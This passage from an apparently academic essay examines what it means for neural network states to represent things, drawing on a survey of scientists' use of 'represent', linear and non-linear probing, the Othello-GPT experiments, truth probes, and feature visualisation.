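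The test also needs a rule about what counts as a description without content. Such a description can include what triggers a state and what the state causes, but it can't pair the state with a condition in the world and then predict that the system will act in a way that suits that condition. That would assign content to the state, even if the description never used the word "represents". Egan could accept this rule and still call the pairing a gloss, so the test can show whether content contributes to an explanation, but it doesn't settle what content is.

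Saying that the snow unit represents snow explains no more than saying that it fires at snow. The second description is no longer than the first and makes the same predictions. "It represents wolves" does worse, because it predicts nothing definite about a wolf on grass until someone adds when the unit makes mistakes, which makes the description longer. If a researcher forces the unit to fire when the network is shown a dog on grass, all three descriptions predict the answer "wolf", as long as they include the unit's effect on the output.

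The delivery robot passes this test. Suppose its state has 100 possible values and it can be sent to 20 destinations. A list of what it does for each state and destination has 2,000 entries. The content claim needs only the 100 pairs of states and places, plus the rule that the robot travels as if it were at the place paired with its state. The content claim also predicts the robot's route to a newly added twenty-first destination, for which the list has no entry. It predicts where the robot will end up if a researcher changes its state by hand, which meets Cao's demand that the content belong to a particular part of the mechanism. If the robot used a separate fixed routine for each destination, these predictions would be wrong.

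Researchers should also agree on a vocabulary before they compare the lengths of their claims, because almost any claim becomes short if someone invents a word for it. If one group is allowed to use the word "snow", for example, its rivals must be allowed to use it too.

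## Survey evidence on how scientists use the word "represent"

Researchers can compare claims about content only if they mean roughly the same thing by "represents". Philosophers have usually inferred what scientists mean by the word from a few examples they chose themselves. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) uses a survey instead.

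### Four invented experiments

Favela and Machery sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised the survey on blogs, mailing lists and social media. 736 people completed it. They excluded some respondents, such as those who couldn't say what the survey had been about, and a small group of cognitive scientists. This left neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Their published statistics imply that about 520 people remained, including roughly 175 neuroscientists. At most about one in twenty of the people they emailed completed the survey, so the sample may lean towards researchers who already found the question interesting.

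Favela and Machery borrowed a method from linguistics in which researchers ask people to apply a word to realistic cases, rather than define it, and infer what they mean by it from their answers. Participants read about invented experiments in which people looked at pictures, such as faces and houses, while scientists recorded activity in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. They then rated six descriptions of that activity from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), with 4 as neutral.

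Two of the descriptions, that the activity "responds to" the pictures and that it "processes" them, were causal. A third was that it "carries information about" them. The other three, "represents", "is about" and "identifies", imply that the activity stands for something, as a sign does. Philosophers call these descriptions intentional.

Each experiment tested something that theories of representation often treat as important.

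| Study | What the descriptions varied | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The activity came from one neuron or from a whole brain area | No effect found |
| 2 | The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| 3 | The area's activity merely correlated with faces, or the area also belonged to a larger network | No effect found |
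| 4 | Nothing; an area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

### What participants were willing to say

A large majority in all three disciplines answered yes to the question "Does cognition involve representations?" Participants were much less sure about particular cases. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal and informational descriptions, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity "represents", "is about" or "identifies" what people saw. Most answers were near the middle, so the average of 4 was not the result of half the participants answering 1 and half answering 7.

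In each of the first three studies, wording accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings. Whether the activity came from one neuron or a whole area accounted for at most 0.1 per cent, and differences between disciplines for about 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. In Study 2, psychologists' ratings of "represents" differed by 0.3 standard deviations between the two versions, while neuroscientists' ratings differed by only 0.1, too little to rule out chance.

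Favela and Machery registered their predictions in advance, and two of them were wrong. They had expected scientists to treat all six descriptions alike and to be willing to say that the brain misrepresents things. This makes it hard to argue that they designed the survey to get the results they wanted.

Favela and Machery concluded in the published paper that the concept of representation may be imprecise, and that scientists should either reform it or eliminate it. *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* (Favela and Machery, 2024) more bluntly called the concept "unclear" and "confused". In a podcast discussion, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Machery explained that a concept is unclear if people who use it have few commitments about what follows from applying it. It is confused if they use one word for two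 different things, in this case representations, which can be wrong, and natural signs, which can't, such as smoke as a sign of fire.

There is fairly good evidence that scientists' concept of representation is unclear. A neutral answer can also come from someone who has a clear concept but too little information, just as a person who knows exactly what murder is will answer "neither agree nor disagree" if told only that somebody died. But Studies 2 and 3 supplied some of the information that might have been missing, and the neuroscientists' answers hardly changed.

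The evidence for confusion is weaker. A reader of the précis suggested that scientists may want to know more about a brain area before saying that it has made a mistake, and Favela and Machery replied that their data can't exclude this. They added only that the face area's function is well known, so responding to a house looks like an error. Another, simpler explanation is that participants who weren't sure the area represented faces had little reason to say that it misrepresented a house as a face.

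### What else a concept might be for

The survey asked scientists to sort brain activity into things that represent and things that don't. Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accepts that they do this without much confidence, but denies that this makes the concept defective, because scientists also use concepts in ways other than sorting. For instance, engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids but would presumably not agree that "the traffic is a fluid", so a survey that asked them to rate that sentence would not show how they use the concept. Richmond suggests testing instead what people can predict or generalise once they have described a system in a certain way, as psychologists have done with the concept of a function. Richmond adds in a footnote that scientists may have answered cautiously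 because they know that philosophers are particular about the word.

This is a good objection to eliminating the concept from neuroscience. It is less useful for defending an interpretability researcher's claim that a direction represents wolves, because that claim does distinguish directions that represent wolves from those that don't. The researcher could make the weaker claim that it's useful to model the direction as if it represented wolves, but this is close to Egan's view that content is a gloss.

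Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, criticizes Study 3 for testing only whether a brain area plays a causal role in a larger system, and not whether it has a function in the sense of something it is supposed to do. Baker proposes a follow-up that would compare a small network found in one species with a large, evolutionarily old one, since participants would be more likely to assume that evolution had shaped the old one for a purpose. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Ben Baker*, doubt that this would change the answers but agree that the question is empirical. The answer matters for teleosemantics, which makes content depend on this kind of function. If scientists ignored it too, teleosemantics could still be the right theory of content, but its defenders could not claim to be spelling out what scientists already mean.

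In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think the ambiguity is unavoidable for now. Neuroscientists use the concept to explain how brains see, remember and decide, and they don't yet know what form a successful explanation will take. It might involve single neurons, whole networks or patterns that unfold over time, so a strict definition would rule out candidates too early. Scientists can still be selective without a definition, as one of the paper's examples shows. Neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see spots when they press on their eyes. Yet scientists say these neurons represent light, not pressure, because only the response to light serves vision. A teleosemantic theory would deal with the disjunction problem in the same way, which suggests that scientists sometimes rely on function even if Study 3 didn't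 detect it.

Hipólito, in *Representation Crisis*, draws a much larger conclusion, that the participants' uncertainty supports embodied approaches to the mind. These approaches treat representing as a skill that people acquire from their culture, not as something that neurons do. But most participants also said that cognition involves representations, and someone can be unsure whether a certain brain area represents faces without thinking that no brain area does. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, answer that the survey favours alternatives to mainstream cognitive science only if sharing a loose concept across disciplines has been of little use.

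Favela and Machery now take seriously the possibility that the imprecision is helpful, although an earlier version of their paper was titled *The Untenable Status Quo* (Favela and Machery, 2022). Biologists in different fields, for example, can talk to each other about genes partly because they don't insist on one definition. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, Machery also doubted that philosophers can reform scientific concepts from outside, because users soon ignore or alter the proposed definition. Favela would still prefer to get rid of the term.

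In the same discussion, Machery described the neuroscientist John Krakauer as sympathetic to eliminating the term from neuroscience, but Krakauer wants to keep the concept of mental representation. In *Where did real representations go*, Krakauer calls tolerating the imprecision a sad fate for such an important concept. He told Middlebrooks that people plainly have mental representations, since injury and disease can selectively destroy the abilities that depend on them. On his view, neuroscientists borrowed the word for neural activity that merely correlates with a stimulus, then hoped this activity would explain mental representation. If that's right, the participants' hesitation was sensible, because they were asked whether to apply a word that suggests much more than the correlation the vignettes described.

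### Zahnoun's explanation from grammar

Scientists are attached to the idea of representations even though they are unsure about particular cases. Zahnoun thinks much of this attachment comes from language. English lets speakers turn a verb into a noun, as when someone who walks "goes for a walk". In the same way, "the brain represents a face" becomes "the brain has a representation of a face", which makes it sound as though the brain contains an object that scientists could locate and count.

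The word "state" makes the same mistake easy because it has two meanings. A person's mental state is usually the condition they are in, such as being anxious. A brain state is a physical arrangement of neurons in a particular place. Speakers easily go from saying that someone *is in* a mental state to saying that they *have* one, and then treat "mental state" as another name for the brain state.

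Zahnoun thinks the metaphor of vehicle and content similarly makes meaning seem like a substance inside the vehicle. Contents are literally what a container holds. He traces the figurative use to books, which are also "volumes" that people can carry, and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example, from 1481, concerns a book's table of contents. He grants that one motive for this comes from science, because a causal explanation needs something that can act as a cause.

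A survey could test some of this by giving half the participants the sentence "this area represents faces" and the other half "this area contains a representation of a face", then asking whether the thing described has a location, or whether it still exists when nobody is looking at a face. If Zahnoun is right, participants who read the noun should give more answers that fit an object. Similar questions could test whether people who read about "mental states" are quicker to place them in the brain than people who read about someone's condition, and whether talk of "content" has a similar effect. Speakers of languages that use fewer nouns of this kind would make a useful comparison.

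Favela and Machery's results fit the hypothesis in one respect. Participants readily agreed that cognition involves "representations" (a noun), but not that a particular activity "represents" a face (a verb). This is only weak evidence, because the two questions differ in many other ways. One was general and the other specific, and a person can be sure that cognition involves representations without being sure that a particular activity represents something. Inman Harvey, commenting on Favela and Machery's précis, also pointed out that people who say yes to the general question may mean different things, since some treat representations as a familiar tool for explaining cognition and others as something that a theory of cognition has to explain.

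A survey of living scientists couldn't show that the metaphor of content began with books, which is a question for historians. It also couldn't show that representations don't exist, because scientists' belief in them could be true even if grammar is the reason they hold it. For that conclusion, Zahnoun needs his separate argument that representing depends on social norms.

His diagnosis also applies only in part to artificial networks. Researchers can locate, copy and change an activation vector, so they can treat the vehicle as a thing without being misled by grammar. The risk is that they also treat its content as a thing, and assume that copying the vector into another network must copy the content too.

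### Usage in machine learning

Favela and Machery found hardly any differences between disciplines, but they left out computer scientists. Baker and colleagues compare usage across a wider range of fields and distinguish three levels. On the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a heart rate represents excitement. They describe this usage as fairly common in machine learning. On the second, a state represents something only if the information is relevant to the system's goals, in a form the system could use, or both. On the third, the system must actually use the state, so that changing it would change what the system does.

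Whether the fusiform face area makes an error depends on the level. Suppose it responds to electrical outlets that look a bit like faces just as it does to real faces. On the first level, it represents "face or face-like object", so its response to an outlet is not an error. On the second, a researcher can assume that its task is to identify other people, which makes the same response an error. The third level requires evidence, such as the findings that electrical stimulation of the area makes people see something like a face and that damage to it impairs face recognition. Participants in Study 4 may have been reluctant to speak of misrepresentation partly because nobody had told them which level to use.

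The levels also lead to different conclusions about neural networks. A layer can't carry more information about a picture than the layer before it, so on the first level no hidden layer represents wolves better than the pixels do. But simple classifiers may be unable to extract the information about wolves from the pixels, and later layers can put it into a more usable form. Someone who says that deeper layers "represent" objects better is therefore using the word in the second-level sense, perhaps without noticing.

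According to Baker and colleagues, neuroscientists often have evidence for the first level, such as a correlation between a neuron and a stimulus, but mean to suggest that other parts of the brain use the information. Philosophers are especially interested in the third level. Usage also varies within machine learning, where some researchers test the third level by feeding one network's activations into the later layers of another and measuring how well the combination performs.

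These descriptions rest on experts' knowledge of their fields rather than a count of papers or answers, so they don't show how common each usage is. Study 3 provides some evidence against the claim about philosophers. If philosophers care so much about use, they should have been more willing to say "represents" when the area belonged to a larger network, but Favela and Machery found no such effect. The description may have given too little detail, though, since being connected to a network doesn't show that the rest of the network relies on the area.

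Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report a marked lack of agreement about what "representation" means in work on brains and AI. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, say that neuroscience still lacks a unified framework for the concept, and propose dimensions for describing representations.

### Asking interpretability researchers

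The survey provides no direct evidence about interpretability researchers. Favela and Machery first planned to collect computer scientists' addresses too, but later told their assistants to focus on other fields. In the comments on the précis, they call the lack of AI researchers a limitation.

Favela and Machery's method would transfer easily to interpretability research. Participants could read about a unit that fires at snow and rate the same six descriptions of it. In other versions, the unit could also fire at white sand, or forcing it to zero could change the network's answers. If researchers accepted "represents" only when zeroing the unit changed the answers, they would share a concept of representation that requires the network to use the unit. Favela and Machery also suggest using text analysis to see which related words scientists use together, and interpretability papers would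 suit this well.

Surveys can show whether researchers share a concept of representation, and so whether a dispute about a unit is about the unit itself or about the word "represent". On a naturalistic account, they can't show whether the unit has content. Chemists once agreed in explaining burning by phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. A vague concept can also refer to something real, since scientists measured temperature long before they had a precise idea of what it was.

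Usage matters more on Zahnoun's account, because there content depends on a community's norms. If interpretability researchers were as neutral about the snow unit as neuroscientists were about the face area, they would presumably have no settled norm for interpreting the unit's firing. On Zahnoun's view, the unit would then represent nothing until they had one.

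## Evidence from probing

When interpretability researchers say that a network represents a property, their evidence is often a probe that can predict that property from the network's activations. Probes take little compute to train and their accuracy scores are easy to compare, but a high score is harder to interpret.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for snow, a researcher runs a network on many pictures and saves the activation vector *h* from one layer each time. Each vector gets the label *y* = 1 if the picture contains snow and *y* = 0 if it doesn't. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then computes

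p = σ(w · h + b),

where w · h is the vector's score along a direction *w*, *b* is a constant, σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *p* is the probability that the probe gives to snow. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average of

−[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ],

which is called the cross-entropy loss. For example, the activations (2, 0, 1) score 2 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If *b* is −1, the probe gives snow a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if there is snow in the picture and 1.31 if there isn't. With more than two labels, the probe has one direction for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

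The researcher then tests the probe on pictures left out of its training and usually reports the share it classifies correctly. If that share is high, *w* is a candidate for the network's "snow direction".

Some researchers use non-linear probes, which are small networks with hidden units. These can find information that isn't available along any single direction, but they can also compute more of the answer themselves. A large enough probe could learn to recognise wolves from raw pixels, but this would not show that the camera represents wolves.

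### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags were random, ELMo could not have learned them, and the probe had to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

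| Probe | Layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did about as well as the linear one on the real tags, but it also learned almost 93 per cent of the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden units to ten made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy.

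The choice of measure also affects which layer looks better. The first layer scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but the second scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, and so can rely on the tag that word usually has. The last row of the table supports this, since a probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's vectors for single words still got 96.3 per cent of the real tags right.

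Control tasks also have a weakness, because they assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, based on tests of a method in which the language model itself produces the labels in response to a trained prompt. The method got 74.48 per cent of the random tags right, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper seems right to question the assumption, because a network that makes words easy to tell apart will make any word-by-word labelling easier to learn.

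A control also has to account for any shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when researchers copied them into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

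A selective probe is probably reading something the network makes available. But probes for "snow" and "white ground" could both be highly selective, and the network might not use what either of them reads.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding adds tests for whether the network uses the information and whether it can get things wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi took their three criteria of information, use and misrepresentation from Harding, who offers them as building blocks for different theories of representation, not as a complete theory.

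The information criterion requires a probe to achieve a low enough loss on new inputs, which guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between the activations and the property. The criterion belongs to the tradition of Dretske's informational theory, and Harding connects it with Shea's requirement that a correlation be exploitable. A probe that works on new inputs shows one way to exploit the correlation.

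To test the use criterion, researchers change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, which Harding calls an "ablate" intervention. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the change. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If it represents whether the subject is singular or plural, removing this information should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model represents grammatical number. This criterion draws on Shea's view that content must help explain how a system performs a task, and it fits Millikan's emphasis on the consumers of a signal.

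The misrepresentation criterion draws on the teleosemantic idea that a state can fail to perform its function. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to a state that represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can "correct" the state by changing it until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the result supports the explanation.

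Both interventions must leave the network's information about other properties roughly as it was. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell which change affected the output. The snow unit fails this requirement, though it passed Ayonrinde and Jaburi's simpler test as a representation of wolves. Forcing the unit to fire when the network is shown a wolf on grass corrects the answer, but it also causes a false positive on a probe for snow. Because there is only one unit, researchers can't change the information about wolves without changing the information about snow. Harding accepts that in some cases like this there may be no fact about which of two correlated properties the activations represent.

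Nobody can check every other property, so researchers have to decide which ones matter. They also have to decide which probes are plausible stand-ins for the way the rest of the network uses the activations, which Harding calls an open problem. One method trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until no linear probe works. A non-linear probe may still succeed afterwards, and the removal may have damaged information about something else.

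The tests also require a task, so Harding stipulates what the system is supposed to do and how to score it, to avoid the dispute about whether networks have meaning independently of people. But the result can depend on this choice. If the same classifier were meant to detect snow, forcing the unit to fire at a wolf on grass would make a right answer wrong. A naturalist can say that training fixed the task, while Zahnoun can say that people did. The tests work equally well either way, so they can't show where the standard of correctness comes from.

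### The Othello network

The best-known probing experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing them on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, each given only as the name of a square. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they trained another version on data that excluded every game beginning with one particular opening move out of the four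 possible. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. Non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe might itself have computed the board. Li and colleagues had a partial answer, since the same kind of probe got more than 25 per cent of squares wrong on the untrained network. The probe therefore couldn't compute the board from just any activations that preserved some information about the moves. But the trained network might have done only part of the computation, and the probe the rest.

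Li and colleagues' editing experiment is better evidence. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They had to repeat the edit at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board.

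The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had not been trained on these positions, so it couldn't have memorized them. This is close to what a predictive test for content requires. Someone who knows the rules of Othello and how the activations correspond to squares can predict what the network will do after a new edit. Without that correspondence, making the same predictions would require an enormous list of triggers and effects, because there are so many possible boards.

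### Was "mine" discovered or chosen?

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network. They labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes for black, white and empty squares reached at most 75.0 per cent accuracy, while probes using the new labels reached 99.6 per cent.

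A little arithmetic explains how relabelling could matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If *c* is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t.

A linear probe can add quantities but can't multiply them. If the network stores *m* and *t* along separate directions, the probe can read "mine" but not "black", and if it stores *c* and *t* instead, the reverse is true. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, so the two sets carry the same information and differ only in how easy they are to read.

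The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc in the same way left 0.02 errors. They also found that some attention heads (the parts of the network that collect information from earlier moves) used only every second move, and so only one player's moves.

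The survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as finding out what the network "actually encodes". Nanda and colleagues are more cautious. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. In their example, a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. An observer could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of the squared distance, which the network needs to apply Newton's law.

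Still, researchers learned something by relabelling the direction "mine". Adding it makes the network act as though a disc is black on Black's turn and white on White's. "Mine" fits both cases, while "black" would lead a researcher to expect a black disc on every turn, so the choice of name isn't arbitrary.

But the experiments don't rule out every alternative. "Mine" can't be entirely literal, because the network predicts both players' moves and doesn't play for either side. "Disc of the same colour as the next one played" describes the direction equally well, as does "disc that could mark the end of a trapped line", since only discs of the mover's colour can do this. These labels differ in meaning but apply to the same discs in every position, so editing the board can't show which is right.

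It is also unclear whether the network represents a *board*, since it received only lists of squares. Sellars's example of following chess by telegraph illustrates that a piece is a king because of its role, not its looks. On this view, a network that tracks the roles of the squares and discs could represent an Othello position even though it has never seen a disc. But people made the rules that determine which position is correct.

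### Later results on Othello

Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels worked even on a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven families of language models, and *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) cites it as evidence that the result holds across architectures. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) draws on several earlier studies to describe a two-step procedure in which the network first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves.

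Chawla and colleagues also trained single networks on two games with different rules. In one pair, the second game was ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares. The directions for corresponding squares had an average similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. Rotating the whole set together, with one rotation per layer, raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. So two sets of directions can play the same role while pointing in different ways, which is another reason to distinguish vehicle from content.

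In another pair of games, the same list of moves could be legal in both but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found and could steer a mechanism in the middle layers that affected which game's rules the network applied. The correct board for such a list depends on which game the moves belong to, so a claim about what the network represents has to specify the game as well as the squares.

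Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure among the directions. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each label. The probe turns the activations into a table of numbers *B*, and scores the claim that square *s* has label *c* as

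r_s · (B f_c).

The probe therefore used the same vector for "mine" on every square. It had 57.5 per cent as many parameters as the linear probes but reached 99 per cent accuracy, and edits based on it worked almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues could also recover the original 192 directions from it. This suggests that the network encodes "C4 is mine" in two parts, one for the square and one for the owner.

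Other results make the board look less central. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the whole correct board. They suggest that when few squares are empty, the network may use simpler rules that don't need the whole board. But editing the network's board in late positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network hadn't stopped using it altogether.

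In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a small sample, and examined their answers for other games. A network that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same board, and should usually distinguish games that lead to different ones. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating same-board games alike and 0.62 for distinguishing the others. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello hadn't improved either score. The trained networks tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves.

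This doesn't contradict the probing results. A network can have the board available in its activations without relying on it when it learns an unrelated task. But the finding suggests that the activations may instead represent whatever about the board matters for the next move. Anyone who ties content to successful use should take this possibility seriously, because the network was trained only to predict the next move.

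Harding's third criterion has had less attention in this work. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues mostly changed a correct board into an incorrect one and found that the predictions changed to match. This shows that the network uses the board state and that an incorrect state could cause errors. To show that misrepresentation explains the network's own mistakes, researchers would have to find an illegal prediction, correct the board in the activations and see whether the prediction improved. A network that almost never errs provides few mistakes to test. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, so it would be a better subject.

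### Probes for truth

Truth probes apply the same method to whole statements. Researchers give a language model statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and train a probe to separate the true from the false. If such a probe worked in general, it might reveal when a model generates a statement while its activations resemble those for false statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar failure in particular layers. It measured the chance that a probe would score a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly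 perfect on other statements of that kind. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, because they almost always scored the false statement higher. In the middle layers, the probes also worked on negated statements.

A score of 0 on negated statements is more informative than a score of 0.5 would be. If the early layers track whether "Paris" and "France" belong together but ignore the word "not", a probe on those layers would look like an excellent truth detector on affirmative statements and get every negated one wrong.

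Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the activations in a way that fits this pattern. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a part that doesn't depend on truth, the activations are roughly

t g + t n q,

where *g* and *q* are fixed vectors. The product *t n* is 1 whenever the statement without its "not" is true, so *q* carries the information that Paris is in France even when the sentence denies it. On affirmative statements, *g* and *q* always go together, and a probe will tend to learn the direction *g* + *q*. Suppose the two vectors are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2. A true affirmative statement then scores 1 + 4 = 5, but a true negated one scores 1 − 4 = −3. If researchers train the probe on both kinds of statement, it can learn to use *g* alone.

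*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. Consistent with this, the same method fails on activations from some layers of a model and works on those from others.

Negation rules out one alternative to truth as the property a probe detects, but not all of them. Adding "not" usually changes whether most people believe a statement and whether the training text supports it, just as it changes whether the statement is true. To separate these properties from truth, researchers need statements where they differ from it, such as common misconceptions or facts that changed after the model's training. But a model can't track a change it has had no information about, so a probe that gives the wrong answer about such a fact may have correctly read a state that was out of date.

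### From concepts to propositions

A truth probe comes closer to reading a belief than a probe for snow does. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that interpretability research should go further and identify a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting that to be true, or giving it some probability. He sets the challenge of "thought logging", recording all of a system's relevant attitudes as they change over time.

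His main reason is that people understand each other in these terms, and he expects them to be central to understanding AI systems too. A list of active concepts would contain "dog", "man" and "bite" whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Even if we knew the full proposition, we wouldn't know whether the system believes it, hopes it is true or is only considering it.

Probes can produce a small version of such a log for the Othello network by listing what is on all 64 squares after each move. The structure that Lee and colleagues found links each square to its label, much as a sentence links a subject to a predicate. But Othello has only 192 claims of this kind. A language model can handle endlessly many propositions, so researchers can't train a probe for each one. They would need a method that identifies the parts of a proposition and how they fit together, even for propositions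 that nobody thought to look for.

Attitudes, such as believing or supposing, are even harder to identify. The Othello network's board state plays a role a bit like belief, since the network predicts moves that would be legal if the board were that way. But the experiments don't distinguish believing that C4 is mine from supposing it, because the network never has to suppose anything. When a language model continues a story in which Paris is in Japan, it does have to suppose things, keeping track of what is true in the story without treating it as a fact about the world. A truth probe that marked "Paris is in Japan" as true throughout the story might be detecting what the model is supposing rather than what it believes. Researchers could test this by asking the model for practical travel advice halfway through the story. If the model sent the traveller to France while the probe still marked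 "Paris is in Japan" as true, the probe wouldn't be detecting the state that guides the model's advice.

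## Evidence from feature visualisation and feature labels

A researcher who trains a probe has to choose a property first, so probing won't reveal that a unit responds to something nobody thought of. Feature visualisation starts from the unit, and researchers work out a label from an image that activates it strongly. Newer methods produce a written label or a paragraph instead of an image. In each case, the label or description may go well beyond what the method measured.

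### Making an image for a unit

The usual technique is activation maximisation. Training changes a network's weights and leaves the pictures alone, whereas activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and changes a picture. If *a*(*x*) is a unit's activation for a picture *x*, a program searches for the picture that maximises

a(x) − λR(x).

Feature visualisation usually starts from random noise. At each step, an algorithm computes which small change to each pixel would increase the activation of the chosen part of the network, and makes that change. After several thousand steps, the noise may have turned into arcs, fur or something like a dog's face.

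The term *R*(*x*) is a regulariser, a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the picture is often full of fine stripes and other tiny patterns. Suppose a striped picture gives a unit an activation of 10 and has a penalty of 6, while a smooth picture of an arc gives 8 and has a penalty of 1. If λ is 0, the striped picture scores higher, by 10 to 8. If λ is 1, the arc scores higher, by 7 to 4. Only the second setting would lead anyone to call the unit a curve detector, although the unit is the same in both cases.

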